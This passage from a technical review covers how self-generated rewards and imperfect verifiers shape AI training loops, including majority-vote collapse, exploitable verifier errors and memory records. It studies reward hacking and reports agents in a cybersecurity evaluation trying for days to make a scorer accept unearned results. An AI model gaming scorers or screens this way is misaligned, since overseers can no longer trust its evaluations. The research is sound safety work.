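Over 600 steps, majority-vote training stayed stable with 32 or 128 problems but collapsed with 512 or more. He and colleagues suggest that training on a few problems changes the model only locally, and they measured about twice as much overall change with 512 problems as with 32. Accuracy on other benchmarks rose even when they picked 32 problems for which almost every majority answer was wrong, so a gain after majority-vote training is poor evidence that the votes were correct. He and colleagues think the training made the model more decisive in general, which helps on any problem where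 its most common answer is already right.

Average accuracy can also hide a model's loss of problems it could once solve. Gupta and Joshi cite Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), who found that three models trained on majority votes lost the ability to solve 21.6% of problems and learned to solve only 0.7%, while their single-attempt accuracy stayed level or rose.

When a model checks its work by majority vote, sampling more responses makes the vote more representative of the answers it tends to give, but cannot correct an answer it favours by mistake. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) notes that this bias is generally impossible to identify without external supervision. The paper's method reduces only the error from small samples, by making updates more cautious when the vote is unreliable.

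Self-checking kept working for longer when the model had to carry out a calculation. In another experiment by He and colleagues, models solved Countdown puzzles and then checked whether their own expressions reached the target. The share of correct rewards fell around step 200, as the generator began to exploit the check, but later recovered, and accuracy on the puzzles kept rising. The result depended on the model's ability to follow instructions. The base model learned with only one of two wordings of the check, while an instruction-trained version learned with both, and its accuracy rose from just over 60% to more than 80%.

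### Training a model to verify

If a model checks its work badly, developers can train that skill directly. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models solve mathematics problems and then judge whether their own solutions were right, rewarding them only for the judging and not for the solving. An answer key supplied the correct verdicts, and each training batch held equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, so models gained no advantage by always saying "correct".

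The model got better at solving problems even though this training didn't reward solving. The table compares this training with the usual kind, which does reward solving, after 1,000 steps of each. Solving accuracy is averaged over six benchmarks, and judging accuracy is measured on solutions written by another model.

| Model | Trained to | Accuracy in solving | Tokens per solution | Accuracy in judging |
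|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | Solve | 20.2% | 1,604 | 46.0% |
| | Judge | 21.7% | 1,227 | 62.3% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | Solve | 28.5% | 3,273 | 55.2% |
| | Judge | 29.5% | 1,936 | 65.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Solve | 38.9% | 4,458 | 68.8% |
| | Judge | 38.4% | 1,152 | 69.5% |

Models trained to judge solved about as many problems as models trained to solve, with much shorter solutions. Chen, Wang and colleagues think that models trained to judge recognise errors more reliably and so do less unnecessary rechecking. They also conclude that training to judge improves solving, but not the reverse. Results from the two smaller models support that conclusion, but on this test those from the largest do not, since training it to solve raised its judging accuracy by 4.4 points, almost as much as the 5.0 points from training it to judge.

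Rewarding a verifier only for correct verdicts cannot teach it to explain what is wrong, because it gets the same reward for rejecting a bad proof whether it blames a valid line or finds the real mistake. DeepSeek used human judgment to fix this problem in DeepSeekMath-V2, released in November 2025. According to Wu and Raghunathan, the developers had people rate the quality of feedback, trained a second model on those ratings, and used that "meta-verifier" to help train the verifier. They then used the results of self-verification as rewards in reinforcement learning. Wu and Raghunathan tried a similar scheme with GPT-5.2 as the meta-verifier and saw little effect, but GPT-5.2 may have been a worse meta-verifier than DeepSeek's specially trained model.

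Their own method, *self-trained verification*, replaces the human ratings with reference solutions. A model that cannot find a mistake unaided can often find it by comparing the attempt with a correct solution. The training has three steps:

1. The generator attempts a problem.
2. Two copies of one model examine the attempt. The "teacher" copy also sees the reference solution, and the "student" does not.
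3. The student writes a verdict and feedback, and training shifts its word probabilities towards those of the teacher. A separate reward encourages correct verdicts.

After training, the student works without reference solutions. Learning from its own text was important. When Wu and Raghunathan instead trained the student to copy the teacher's feedback, it gained nothing. They attribute this to the difference between the teacher's text and the text the student continues from when it works alone.

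Researchers tested a trained verifier in revision loops of up to 20 rounds, with Qwen3-8B as the generator. On mathematics problems that this generator normally solved less than a fifth of the time, final accuracy was 27.4% with the trained verifier and 20.6% with an untrained one. A trained verifier half the size reached 26.4%. On science questions that the generator had got wrong in every initial attempt, accuracy was 1.5% without a verifier, 2.1% with an untrained verifier and 21.0% with a trained one. Qwen3-235B, a model about thirty times larger, scored 8.0% on the same questions without verification.

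The untrained verifier's scores rose from round to round while the generator's accuracy did not improve, so the revisions were becoming more convincing but not more correct. When the two verifiers accepted the same share of solutions, the ones the trained verifier accepted were three to five times as likely to be right.

Training the generator inside this loop also improved its first attempts, and the benefit was larger with the verifier present. On the hardest mathematics problems, final accuracy reached 27.3%, compared with 16.1% for a generator given ordinary training with the same amount of computation. The trained verifier mattered more for revision than for first attempts. Across all the problems, the generator trained on its own feedback nearly matched the full method on first attempts but was 3.9 points behind after 20 rounds.

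The name "self-trained" can mislead. The method used no stronger model, but the verifier learned from reference solutions, and the generator's reward still depended on known answers. The method therefore uses outside information during training instead of at the time of use. Wu and Raghunathan trained the generator in the loop only once, so it remains open whether a better generator and a better verifier could keep improving each other.

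### Adding a little external checking

A loop can keep its self-generated labels and check only some of them. *JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) did this with Lean. For each problem, a model wrote eight responses, and their most common answer became the candidate. The translation-and-proof pipeline described earlier then tried to prove the candidate correct. If it succeeded, every response with that answer received a reward, so one proof attempt covered all eight responses.

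A failed proof attempt may mean that the answer is wrong or only that the pipeline did not find a proof. After a failed attempt, the method slightly penalised the most common answer and favoured the more popular of the remaining answers. The table shows average scores over nine benchmarks of mathematics, programming and general tasks.

| Training reward | Qwen3 1.7B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
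| Majority vote | 32.6 | 30.9 | 41.4 |
| Lean check, no reward without a proof | 33.5 | 30.6 | 43.2 |
| Lean check, with the fallback rule | 35.4 | 31.9 | 43.9 |
| True answers | 35.6 | 31.5 | 43.9 |

The full method performed as well as training on true answers, without using any. The Lean check alone accounts for most of the gain over voting in the largest model, about a third of it in Qwen3 1.7B, and none of it in Llama, so the fallback rule was also important.

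Chen, Fu and colleagues also tried rewarding the majority answer whenever the proof attempt failed. The average for Qwen2.5 7B dropped to 34.2, seven points below plain voting, which they attribute to reinforcing false agreement. But under their formula, this version rewards the majority answer whether or not a proof exists, just as plain voting does. The difference must then come from variation between runs or from some unreported difference in training. Either would make the smaller differences in the table less certain.

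An external check can help even if most of the answers it accepts are wrong. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Liao et al., 2026) uses a software tool to check responses before taking a vote among them. Gupta and Joshi report that only 25% to 39% of the responses the tool accepted were right. Giving the accepted responses extra weight still beat plain majority-vote training in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark.

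Suppose, for example, that 10 of 100 responses give the right answer, 15 share one wrong answer and the other 75 are scattered. The tool accepts 6 of the 10 right responses, 3 of the 15 and 15 of the 75, so only a quarter of what it accepts is right. If each accepted response counts as five votes and each rejected one as a single vote, the right answer beats the shared wrong answer by 34 votes to 27, whereas it would lose an unweighted vote by 10 to 15. In the study, discarding every rejected response did worse than weighting the votes. Discarding removes the right answer whenever the tool rejects every response that gives it, while a weighted vote still counts those responses.

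When no tool is available, people can label some of the problems with correct answers. Gupta and Joshi report that in *When Self-Belief Misleads* (Wang et al., 2026), labeling 20% of the problems prevented collapse if the researchers chose the problems deliberately, but not if they chose them at random. The choice matters because a label changes the rewards only where the majority answer is wrong. In the tool-verification study, the majority was wrong on about 26% of MATH-500 problems. At that rate, 20 random labels per 100 problems would correct about 5 of the 26 errors, while 20 perfectly placed labels would correct 20. No method can place them perfectly, because a confident wrong majority looks the same as a confident right one until somebody checks the answer.

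## What verifier errors do to the loop

The generator learns from the verifier's wrong judgments as well as its correct ones. Some errors only slow learning. Others reward a kind of wrong answer that is easier to produce than the right one, so further training makes the system worse. The outcome depends less on how often the verifier errs than on whether the generator can learn to produce the wrong answers that the verifier accepts.

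### Random errors and the learning threshold

When a verifier's errors are random, depending only on whether an answer is good, Youden's index predicts the direction of training:

J = TPR − FPR.

J is 1 for a perfect verifier, 0 for one that accepts good and bad answers equally often, and negative for one that accepts bad answers more often than good ones.

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom et al., 2026) derives this result for Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, which removes whatever good and bad responses earn in common. With a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 60%, a good response earns 0.9 on average and a bad one 0.6, a difference of J = 0.3. GRPO then divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, σ, so the difference becomes J/σ.

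Let q be the share of bad responses to a problem and η the learning rate. The share changes over time as

dq/dt = −η · (J/σ) · q²(1 − q)².

If J is positive, q falls towards 0. If J is zero, q has no tendency to move, and if J is negative, q rises towards 1. The last factor slows progress when nearly all responses are bad or nearly all are good. With a perfect verifier, the model improves more than four times as fast on a problem it solves half the time as on one it solves one time in ten.

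The size of J affects how fast the model learns. When half of the responses are bad, a verifier with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5% trains the model about 85% as fast as a perfect one. Raising the FPR to 60% cuts that to about 35%. Rad and colleagues conclude that, as long as J is positive, random errors change the speed of learning but not the final outcome.

They tested the threshold by training Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems and randomly flipping the test suites' verdicts. The untrained model solved about 12.8% of 594 validation problems on the first attempt. The table shows accuracy after 1,410 training steps, averaged over five runs.

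| J | TPR | FPR | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 50% | 60% | 0.2% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| 0.3 | 100% | 70% | 14.6% |
| 0.3 | 30% | 0% | 16.0% |
| 0.7 | 90% | 20% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 100% | 0% | 20.8% |

A verifier only slightly worse than chance destroyed almost all of the model's ability, while one at chance left it nearly unchanged.

### How a delay becomes a loss

Of the two models trained with verifiers that had a J of 0.3, the one whose verifier accepted 70% of bad programs scored 1.4 points lower than the one whose verifier rejected 70% of good programs. The equation predicts this difference on hard problems. If the model solves a problem 13% of the time, a verifier with only false negatives rarely gives a reward, so σ is small (about 0.19) and each reward has a larger effect. With only false positives, σ is about 0.44, and learning is less than half as fast.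 Once the model solves a problem more than half of the time, the equation predicts faster learning with only false positives.

That calculation assumes very large groups. Rad and colleagues sampled eight responses per problem. With groups of that size and at these rates, about 73% of groups under the stricter verifier would contain no accepted response, so the model would learn nothing from them. The advantage of false negatives over false positives therefore also depends on group size and task difficulty.

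The claim that noise changes only the rate of learning also depends on unlimited training. None of the noisy runs had caught up with the clean one after 1,410 steps, so the experiment confirms that noise delays learning but not that the noisy runs eventually recover. A developer who can train for only that many steps ends up with a worse model if the verifier is noisy.

Many training set-ups also include a *KL penalty*, which discourages the model from moving far from its original version. Rad and colleagues show that the share of bad responses then settles where the push from the reward balances the pull of the penalty. A lower J weakens the push, so the share settles at a higher level, and longer training cannot remove the difference. The penalty also prevents complete collapse when J is negative.

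Gupta and Joshi report how much these conditions can matter. In one study with a fixed budget and a KL penalty, random flips lowered scores by between 0.2 and 30.7 points, depending largely on the model. Another study flipped the rewards on 40% of its questions, which gives J = 0.2, and Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without noise. But Llama 3.1 8B collapsed when 30% of rewards were flipped, where J is 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning. J also doesn't explain why purely random rewards have improved some models.

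### A wrong answer that always passes

J is constant only if the TPR and FPR are. An *exploitable error* is a false positive that the generator can learn to trigger. As it learns, the FPR rises.

Suppose 10% of a generator's answers are good, and the verifier accepts 90% of those. Another 5% are wrong in one particular way that the verifier always accepts. The remaining 85% are wrong in other ways, and the verifier accepts 5% of them. Suppose also that after each round, the generator learns to reproduce the mix of accepted answers exactly.

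| Rounds completed | Good answers | Wrong, always accepted | Other wrong answers | Acceptance rate | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 5% | 85% | 18% | 0.80 |
| 1 | 49% | 27% | 23% | 73% | 0.34 |
| 2 | 61% | 38% | 2% | 92% | −0.06 |
| 3 | 59% | 41% | 0% | 94% | −0.10 |
| 4 | 57% | 43% | 0% | 94% | −0.10 |
| 10 | 41% | 59% | 0% | 96% | −0.10 |
| 20 | 20% | 80% | 0% | 98% | −0.10 |

Accuracy rises for two rounds because the verifier removes nearly all of the ordinary wrong answers. After that, almost all the remaining wrong answers are of the kind that always passes, and the ratio of good answers to these is multiplied by 0.9 each round. The acceptance rate rises in every round, even as accuracy falls. The verifier applies the same rules throughout, but its FPR goes from 10% to 96% in two rounds because the generator's mistakes change. This change can't be predicted from the verifier's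 initial J of 0.80.

Under perfect updating, the type of answer with the highest acceptance rate eventually takes over. If the verifier also accepted every good answer, the ratio of good to exploitable answers would stay at two to one and accuracy would level off at 67%. If the exploitable answers passed only 80% of the time, good answers would take over. Reducing wrong rejections can therefore help even when the main danger is wrong acceptances.

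A rare exploitable error takes longer to do damage, so a short trial can miss it. If the wrong answers that the verifier always accepts made up only 0.1% of the initial mix, accuracy would reach 98.5% after three rounds and still be 97% after ten, but would fall below 50% in round 44.

### Delay, plateau and collapse

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (May 2026), Egashira, Vero and colleagues planted known errors in an otherwise perfect verifier and tracked the true accuracy of two models during training. The models added and subtracted decimal numbers, with new problems at each of 500 training steps. Before training, Qwen3-1.7B-Base answered 20.6% of test problems correctly and OLMo3-7B 16.2%.

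| Planted error | Qwen3 1.7B | OLMo3 7B | Effect on training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% | |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% | Delay |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% | Delay |
| Rejects right answers in a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% | Delay |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% | Plateau |
| Accepts any answer containing word A | 64.3% | 54.3% | Plateau |
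| Accepts any answer containing word B | 0.6% | 2.0% | Collapse |

When the verifier rejected correct answers, it mostly caused delays, even if the rejections followed a pattern, because the models could learn to avoid the forms it rejected. They managed this even when the verifier at first rejected almost every correct answer.

Patterned false positives did lasting damage. When the verifier accepted answers that were only close to correct, its false positive rate reached nearly 100% by about step 50. Almost every response then received the same reward, so the models had nothing left to learn from.

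The two words had different effects because word A appeared in mostly correct worked solutions, while word B came with a style of answer that was usually wrong. A model that plateaus can also keep much of its ability. The Qwen model trained with word A solved 90% of problems at least once in 16 attempts, compared with 91% after clean training and 4% after training with word B.

Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with the *conditional advantage* of an error. They take the responses that trigger the error, calculate the score each would receive in its group from a perfect verifier, and average those scores. A positive value means that responses with the trigger are better than average. The researchers then ran OLMo3-7B with 51 different three-word phrases as triggers, one per run. Four of the runs show the pattern:

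| Starting frequency of the phrase | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |

A common phrase that accompanied wrong answers caused collapse. A rarer phrase of the same type faded and did almost no harm, because right answers earned the reward without it. Phrases that accompanied right answers spread whether they were common or rare, and led to plateaus.

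A lower initial error rate did not guarantee a better outcome. One verifier accepted wrong answers on both sides of the true value, while another accepted them on only one side, which halved the range of wrong answers that could pass. The one-sided error did more damage, especially to OLMo3-7B, probably because it pushed the model to err consistently in one direction.

The effect also depended on how reliably word B earned a reward. When it was rewarded only 80% of the time, it no longer caused complete collapse, and at 50% the models stopped exploiting it. This agrees with the three-class example, where a wrong answer survives only if it passes at least as often as a good one.

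### Errors shared by many problems

The three-class calculation cannot explain the collapse with word B. The verifier accepted every right answer in that experiment, so perfect updating would have kept the ratio of right answers to exploitable ones constant. Real training changes one set of weights used for every problem, so what the model learns from one problem can affect its answers to others.

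In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) isolated this effect in a model small enough to calculate the probability of every answer. The model learned 64 single-digit multiplication problems. For each problem, the verifier accepted the right answer and one wrong answer, so the researchers could vary how many problems shared the same wrong answer while keeping the number of errors constant.

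Before training, 12.8% of accepted answers were wrong. When the verifier accepted a different wrong answer for each problem, training cut this share to 2.5%, and true accuracy reached 97.4%. When it accepted the same wrong answer for all 64 problems, the share ended at 16.0% on average and accuracy at 84.0%. This average increase in the share was within the margin of error, and half of the ten runs ended below the starting level. At a higher learning rate, the shared error grew in all ten runs. Giving each problem its own copy of the parameters removed the effect of sharing a wrong answer.

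Suppose the model gives the same wrong answer equally often on every problem, and the verifier accepts half of all the model's responses. The wrong answer's reward is then 0.5 above average on problems where the verifier accepts it and 0.5 below average on the rest. If the verifier accepts it on 70% of problems, the net push is 0.7 × 0.5 − 0.3 × 0.5 = +0.2, so training makes the answer more common everywhere, even on problems where the verifier rejects it. If the verifier accepts it on only 20% of problems, the net push is −0.3. The push is positive when the share of problems on which the verifier accepts the answer exceeds its overall acceptance rate. Li and colleagues give a weighted version of this rule, in which a problem counts for more if the model often gives the wrong answer there. As training raises the overall acceptance rate, an error that grew at first can start to shrink.

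Developers who can repair only some of a verifier's errors should therefore start with the wrong answers that the model repeats across many problems. Li and colleagues compared two repairs that removed the same number of errors, and the resulting models differed by up to 38 points in true accuracy. The experiment used a tiny model and an artificial task, so the size of this difference may not carry over to language models.

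### When an imperfect verifier is good enough

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) report much milder effects in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*. They trained Qwen3 8B on MBPP's programming tasks and reversed every test result in a random share of groups. The average score stayed within one point of clean training with up to 20% of groups reversed, and within about two points with 30%. The losses could be larger within the margins of error, and the validation set had only 90 problems.

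Flipping the verifier's verdict on every response in a group exactly reverses the group's scores. If this happens with probability r, the average training signal is 1 − 2r times the clean one, and J is also 1 − 2r. At r = 20%, the average signal still points in the right direction, at 60% of its clean strength. Flipping verdicts on individual responses at random is worse because it scrambles the comparisons within a group. At a 10% flip rate, the best score was 0.891 when whole groups were flipped and 0.864 when individual responses were flipped, compared with 0.900 for clean training.

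The same study also shows a limit to this tolerance. Plesner and colleagues replaced the tests with language models that predicted whether each program would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the best score was 0.871. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the score peaked at 0.704 and later fell to 0.652, while the judge's reward kept rising. Each result comes from a single run, and the judges differed in more than their error rates, but the run with the smaller judge fits the pattern of an exploitable error.

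Gupta and Joshi find that the type of error explains most of the apparent disagreement between studies. Studies that found noisy rewards tolerable mostly flipped verdicts at random, while those that reported collapse mostly used verifiers with errors the model could learn to trigger. In one of these, five of ten runs against a language-model judge collapsed on MATH.

Some errors follow a pattern, but the generator cannot exploit them. Gupta and Joshi report that the faulty MBPP tests in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* raised the training reward by 8.4 points but changed accuracy on new problems by only 0.2 points, and that the rewarded errors did not grow over 800 steps. Wrong answer keys did more harm when they contained the model's own typical mistakes. Average accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the labels were wrong in this way, and by 9.8 points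 when all of them were.

Whether an exploitable error matters also depends on the generator. Egashira and colleagues trained an instruction-tuned Qwen model that never produced word B, and it learned normally. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which six models learned from examples that included a few cases of cheating. During later reinforcement learning, two of them, both Qwen models, began to cheat and then collapsed. A verifier that is safe for one generator may therefore be unsafe for a stronger one.

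### Warning signs

The clearest warning is a reward that rises while an independent measure of quality falls. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) measures this divergence as the *reward–correctness gap*, the verifier's average reward minus the share of answers that pass a stricter check. The stricter check can also be wrong, so a gap of zero does not prove that the verifier is sound.

Training logs alone cannot show whether a verifier has accepted wrong answers. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves this by comparing two possible worlds, one where every accepted answer is correct and one where some are wrong. The verifier gives the same verdicts in both, so the rewards, weights and updates are also the same. Telling the two worlds apart requires other information about which answers are correct.

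Moya and colleagues also work out when accuracy falls even as the reward rises. Let a be the share of answers that the verifier accepts and h the share of accepted answers that are wrong. If the verifier accepts every correct answer, true accuracy is a(1 − h). If a rises from 60% to 80% while h rises from 30% to 55%, accuracy falls from 42% to 36%.

The size of the outside audit determines what it can detect. If 5% of accepted answers are wrong, a random sample of 59 has a 95% chance of containing at least one wrong answer. Measuring a trend requires a larger sample. In the three-class example, a sample of 100 answers has a standard error of about five points, so it could not reliably detect the fall from 61% to 57% between rounds 2 and 4, but it would probably reveal the fall to 41% by round 10.

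A reward that stops varying is another warning sign. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to explain why programs allowed or blocked requests. They trained with seven kinds of faulty verifier but could still score every explanation correctly, because they could compute exactly which features of a request had determined each decision. One verifier checked only whether the explanation stated the right decision. Almost every response did, so 137 of 150 training steps provided no learning signal.

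Another verifier tested whether the reasons in an explanation were sufficient for the decision, but not whether they were all relevant. Its score reached 0.940 while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Training on the exact score raised the true score to 0.871 on average. A language-model verifier caused no visible harm, so such verifiers are not necessarily more dangerous than hand-written rules.

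Arunkumar and colleagues could partly predict these outcomes before training. They gave each verifier pairs of explanations of known quality and measured how often it preferred the worse one. The verifier that checked only decisions did so 50.4% of the time, no better than chance, and the one that checked for sufficient reasons did so 20.8% of the time. For the same rate of wrong preferences, verifiers that scored too high on average did about 2.3 times as much damage as those that scored too low. Further runs confirmed that verifiers that scored too high did more damage, but did not confirm the size of the difference.

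An AI system can also try to pass evaluations and data screens without meeting their purpose. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation spent days trying to get its scorer to accept results they had not earned, according to an investigation by METR and Redwood Research (summarised in Greenblatt 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). In an October 2026 stress test at Anthropic, Balcells Obeso and colleagues showed that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned (*Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*). An outside audit therefore needs protection from the system it measures, and passing one check should not count as proof that the system is safe.

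### Remedies

Different verifier errors need different remedies, and researchers have tested few of these remedies on more than one kind of error. Gupta and Joshi collected the results in the first three rows of the table below.

| Remedy | Errors in the tests | Result | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjust updates for known error rates | Random errors and rejections caused by format | A score of 31.2 instead of 20.4 in one test | Failed on labels that repeated the model's own mistakes |
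| Recheck rejected answers with a small model | Wrong rejections by fixed rules | 2.6 to 2.8 points higher | May add wrong acceptances |
| Retrain a judge on its known errors | Exploitable errors of one judge | Prevented all eight collapses | A new search found more errors |
| Use a perfect verifier on some steps | Planted exploitable errors | Turned plateaus into delays | Collapse required a perfect verdict every second step |
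| Audit some accepted answers and correct the updates | Planted exploitable errors | 95.2% correct instead of 2.2% | Shown only on a very small model |

Adjusting the updates can restore the strength of a signal that random errors have weakened. The adjustment requires estimates of the error rates, and those estimates go out of date if the generator learns to trigger an error. Gupta and Joshi found no test of this method against exploitable errors.

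A better verifier may also help less than its accuracy suggests. One model-based checker was far more accurate than a standard rule-based one on a fixed set of answers, but using it as the reward raised the trained model's score by only 0.8 points.

Egashira and colleagues tried the fourth remedy by alternating between the faulty verifier and a perfect one. Where training had plateaued, using the perfect verifier for one step in ten was enough to keep the models improving. By then the faulty verifier accepted almost everything and no longer influenced the models, so they learned from the perfect verifier's steps. In the collapsing runs, the faulty verifier rewarded bad behaviour between those steps, and the perfect verifier was needed every second step to prevent collapse. In most cases, the models kept triggering the error even as their answers became correct.

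Moya and colleagues use audits more directly. Their method estimates which change to the weights would make the audited errors less likely, then removes the part of that change that would alter the overall acceptance rate. If acceptance stays the same and accepted errors become rarer, correct answers must become more common. They tested the method on a half-billion-parameter model that had already been trained on both correct answers and accepted wrong ones. After ordinary training, 99.4% of the model's answers were accepted but only 2.2% were correct. Auditing every accepted answer raised the correct share to 97.2%, and auditing a random quarter of them raised it to 95.2%.

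How a loop uses true verdicts matters as much as how many it has. In an arithmetic experiment from *Decision-Observable Reinforcement Learning* (2026), training on an imperfect learned reward raised that reward to 0.959 while true accuracy fell from a peak of 81.8% to 31.8%. Replacing 5% of the rewards with true verdicts left accuracy at 32.0%, and replacing 20% raised it only to 44.8%. A method that instead used true verdicts to correct the learned reward reached 98.1% accuracy with 1,288 verdicts, about the same accuracy as full verification reached with 25,600. The count of 1,288 excludes 4,096 labels that the researchers used to build the reward model. With those included, the method used about a fifth as many labels as full verification, rather than a twentieth.

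In the same experiment, a KL penalty ten times larger slowed the decline in accuracy but did not stop it. Accuracy ended at 79.8% and was still falling. The penalty limits how far the model moves, but it contains no information about which accepted answers are wrong. Stopping early has the same limitation.

For exploitable errors, the evidence favours regularly auditing the generator's current answers, feeding the results back as corrections, and keeping separate cases for the final evaluation. But the evidence is still narrow. Gupta and Joshi found only seven studies that tested a defence against these errors during reinforcement learning, each on one task or a few models, and 44 of the 46 training studies in their survey used a Qwen model.

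## Deciding what the loop keeps

When a verifier accepts a wrong output, the error does lasting harm only if the loop stores it. The form in which the loop stores it determines how many later tasks the error affects and whether anyone can find and remove it.

### Five forms of record

| Record | What the loop writes | What must pass first | How it reaches the generator | How it goes bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
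| Fine-tuned weights | Changes to the model's parameters | Each answer, through a filter or reward | Through every later output | Errors spread to other tasks, and nobody can delete one alone |
| Skill library | Instructions or code for a type of task | Ideally, a trial on tasks of that type | The system selects a skill for the task | The agent uses a skill where it does not fit |
| Notes | Short lessons from earlier attempts | Often only a model's verdict on the attempt | A search adds similar notes to the prompt | A wrong lesson shapes the attempts that later lessons come from |
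| Program archive | Many programs with their scores | An evaluation that runs each program | Prompts include a sample of programs | Lucky scores steer the search, which also repeats discarded work |
| Single best version | One program or configuration | A higher score than the current version | Every attempt starts from it | A lucky score blocks better candidates |

Training a model on its own accepted answers can spread errors to other tasks and narrow the range of answers the model gives. The other four records are usually text or code outside the model.

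*Parthenon Law* (Geng and Liu, 2026) describes a library of 1,251 skills for legal work. Each skill is a text file that lists the sources an agent should read, the checks it should run and what the finished document must contain. The system picks the file by the task's identifier. Before a skill enters the library, an audit given only the task's title and the skill's text rewrites any case-specific details as general procedure. The audit keeps answers out of the library but cannot show whether the skill helps.

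A skill that worked before can fail on the next task. In *Review the Episodes, Refine the Lessons* (2026), agents controlling a robot followed stored recipes that included coordinates. The agents failed in 93 of 510 test episodes, and in 41 of those failures they replayed the stored coordinates. In all 20 attempts at a nut-tightening task, the robot made more than half of its movements to stored positions. It succeeded 14 times and failed 6 times, and the agent could not tell from past success when the recipe would stop working.

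Keeping only the best version avoids having to choose among entries, but it discards any program that scores worse now and could lead to a better one after a few more changes. A program archive keeps these programs so that the loop can build on them later.

### AlphaEvolve's archive

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop with six steps. To start AlphaEvolve, a person supplies a complete but possibly crude program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluation function that returns one or more scores.

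1. The system samples a parent program from the archive, along with several other programs to serve as inspiration.
2. It builds a prompt from these programs, their scores and outputs, and the instructions for the task.
3. A language model proposes edits, each giving a passage of the parent program and its replacement. The original version used a fast model for most proposals and a stronger one for occasional better ideas.
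4. The system applies the edits to produce a child program.
5. The evaluator runs the child on small or easy tests, and moves on to harder ones only if the results are good enough.
6. The child enters the archive with its scores and outputs, and later prompts can include it.

The published pseudocode adds every child the evaluator has scored to the archive. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes a stricter rule that returns only correct programs with top scores.

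If the first step always chose the highest-scoring program, the archive would work much like a single best version. AlphaEvolve's sampling draws on two older methods that prevent this. *MAP-Elites* divides programs into cells by features such as length or running time, and keeps the best program in each cell. If an archive holds a short program scoring 70 and a long one scoring 85, a new short program scoring 75 replaces the old short one, although the long one beats both. The *island* method splits the population into groups that evolve separately and sometimes exchange programs, so an early success cannot immediately take over the whole search.

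Novikov and colleagues do not spell out how they combine the two methods, but *CODEEVOLVE* (Assumpção, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) gives the rules of an open system that uses both. Each island copies its leading programs to its neighbours, except for the best one, which is not copied so that the islands stay different. No program migrates more than once. A program that crashes scores zero, but the system keeps its error log for later prompts.

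The archive lets improvements build on one another. AlphaEvolve took 15 rounds of edits to develop its program for finding faster ways to multiply matrices. One method the program found multiplies two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications instead of 49.

### Notes on successes and failures

A program archive needs an evaluator that can run each entry. Many agents do work that no program can score, such as finding information on a website, so they keep written lessons instead of programs. *ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) stores each lesson as a title, a one-sentence description and a few lines of advice.

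When a new task arrives, the system searches for the most similar earlier tasks and adds their notes to the agent's instructions. After the agent attempts the task, a language model judges whether it succeeded, without access to a correct answer. The system then extracts strategies from attempts judged successful and warnings from those judged to have failed. It stores these notes without testing them.

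On WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on simulated websites, Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 40.5% of tasks with no memory and 48.8% with ReasoningBank. A system that stored raw records of past attempts reached 42.1%, and one that stored workflows from successful attempts reached 44.1%. Comparing five attempts at each task before writing the notes raised ReasoningBank's result to 51.8%. The comparison helps because a step that appears in both successful and failed attempts probably did not cause the success.

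### When a stored lesson is wrong

An agent can draw a wrong lesson even from a real success. In the robot study, one task was to place a pen in a holder. In four of the seven training successes, the system registered success only during a late adjustment, when the pen already seemed to be in place. The agent wrote in its notes that the cause was uncertain but recommended late adjustments anyway. With these notes, the robot succeeded in 5 of 20 test episodes.

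Agents also tend to trust their notes too much. *MemDev-Bench* (2026) tested five memory systems for coding agents, including on 76 tasks that an agent without memory had solved in all three attempts. In 115 of the failures, memory had visibly shaped the wrong decision. Some agents applied an old solution to the wrong part of the code, some changed more than the task required, and some kept following the old solution after the evidence contradicted it.

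Deleting a wrong note may not stop its advice from returning. Suppose a shopping agent notes that it should always enter a discount code before paying. Later attempts follow the note, and many succeed for other reasons. If someone deletes the note, the records of those successes still contain the discount step, so the next summary may recommend it again. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) calls this *error reproduction*. It reports associations between earlier and later rules that fit this account but do not prove it.

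Their proposed remedy is to keep records of past attempts but no rules. For each new task, the agent either reads relevant records directly or writes temporary guidance from them, which it discards afterwards. They compared this method with others on household, shopping and science tasks in text environments, using three models and ten rounds of memory updates. Averaged over the nine combinations of model and benchmark, success rates on held-out tasks were:

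| What the agent keeps | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 40.6% |
| Rules and summaries | 49.0% |
| Rules, summaries and records of attempts | 49.3% |
| Records of attempts | 53.5% |
| Records of attempts, with temporary guidance | 59.9% |

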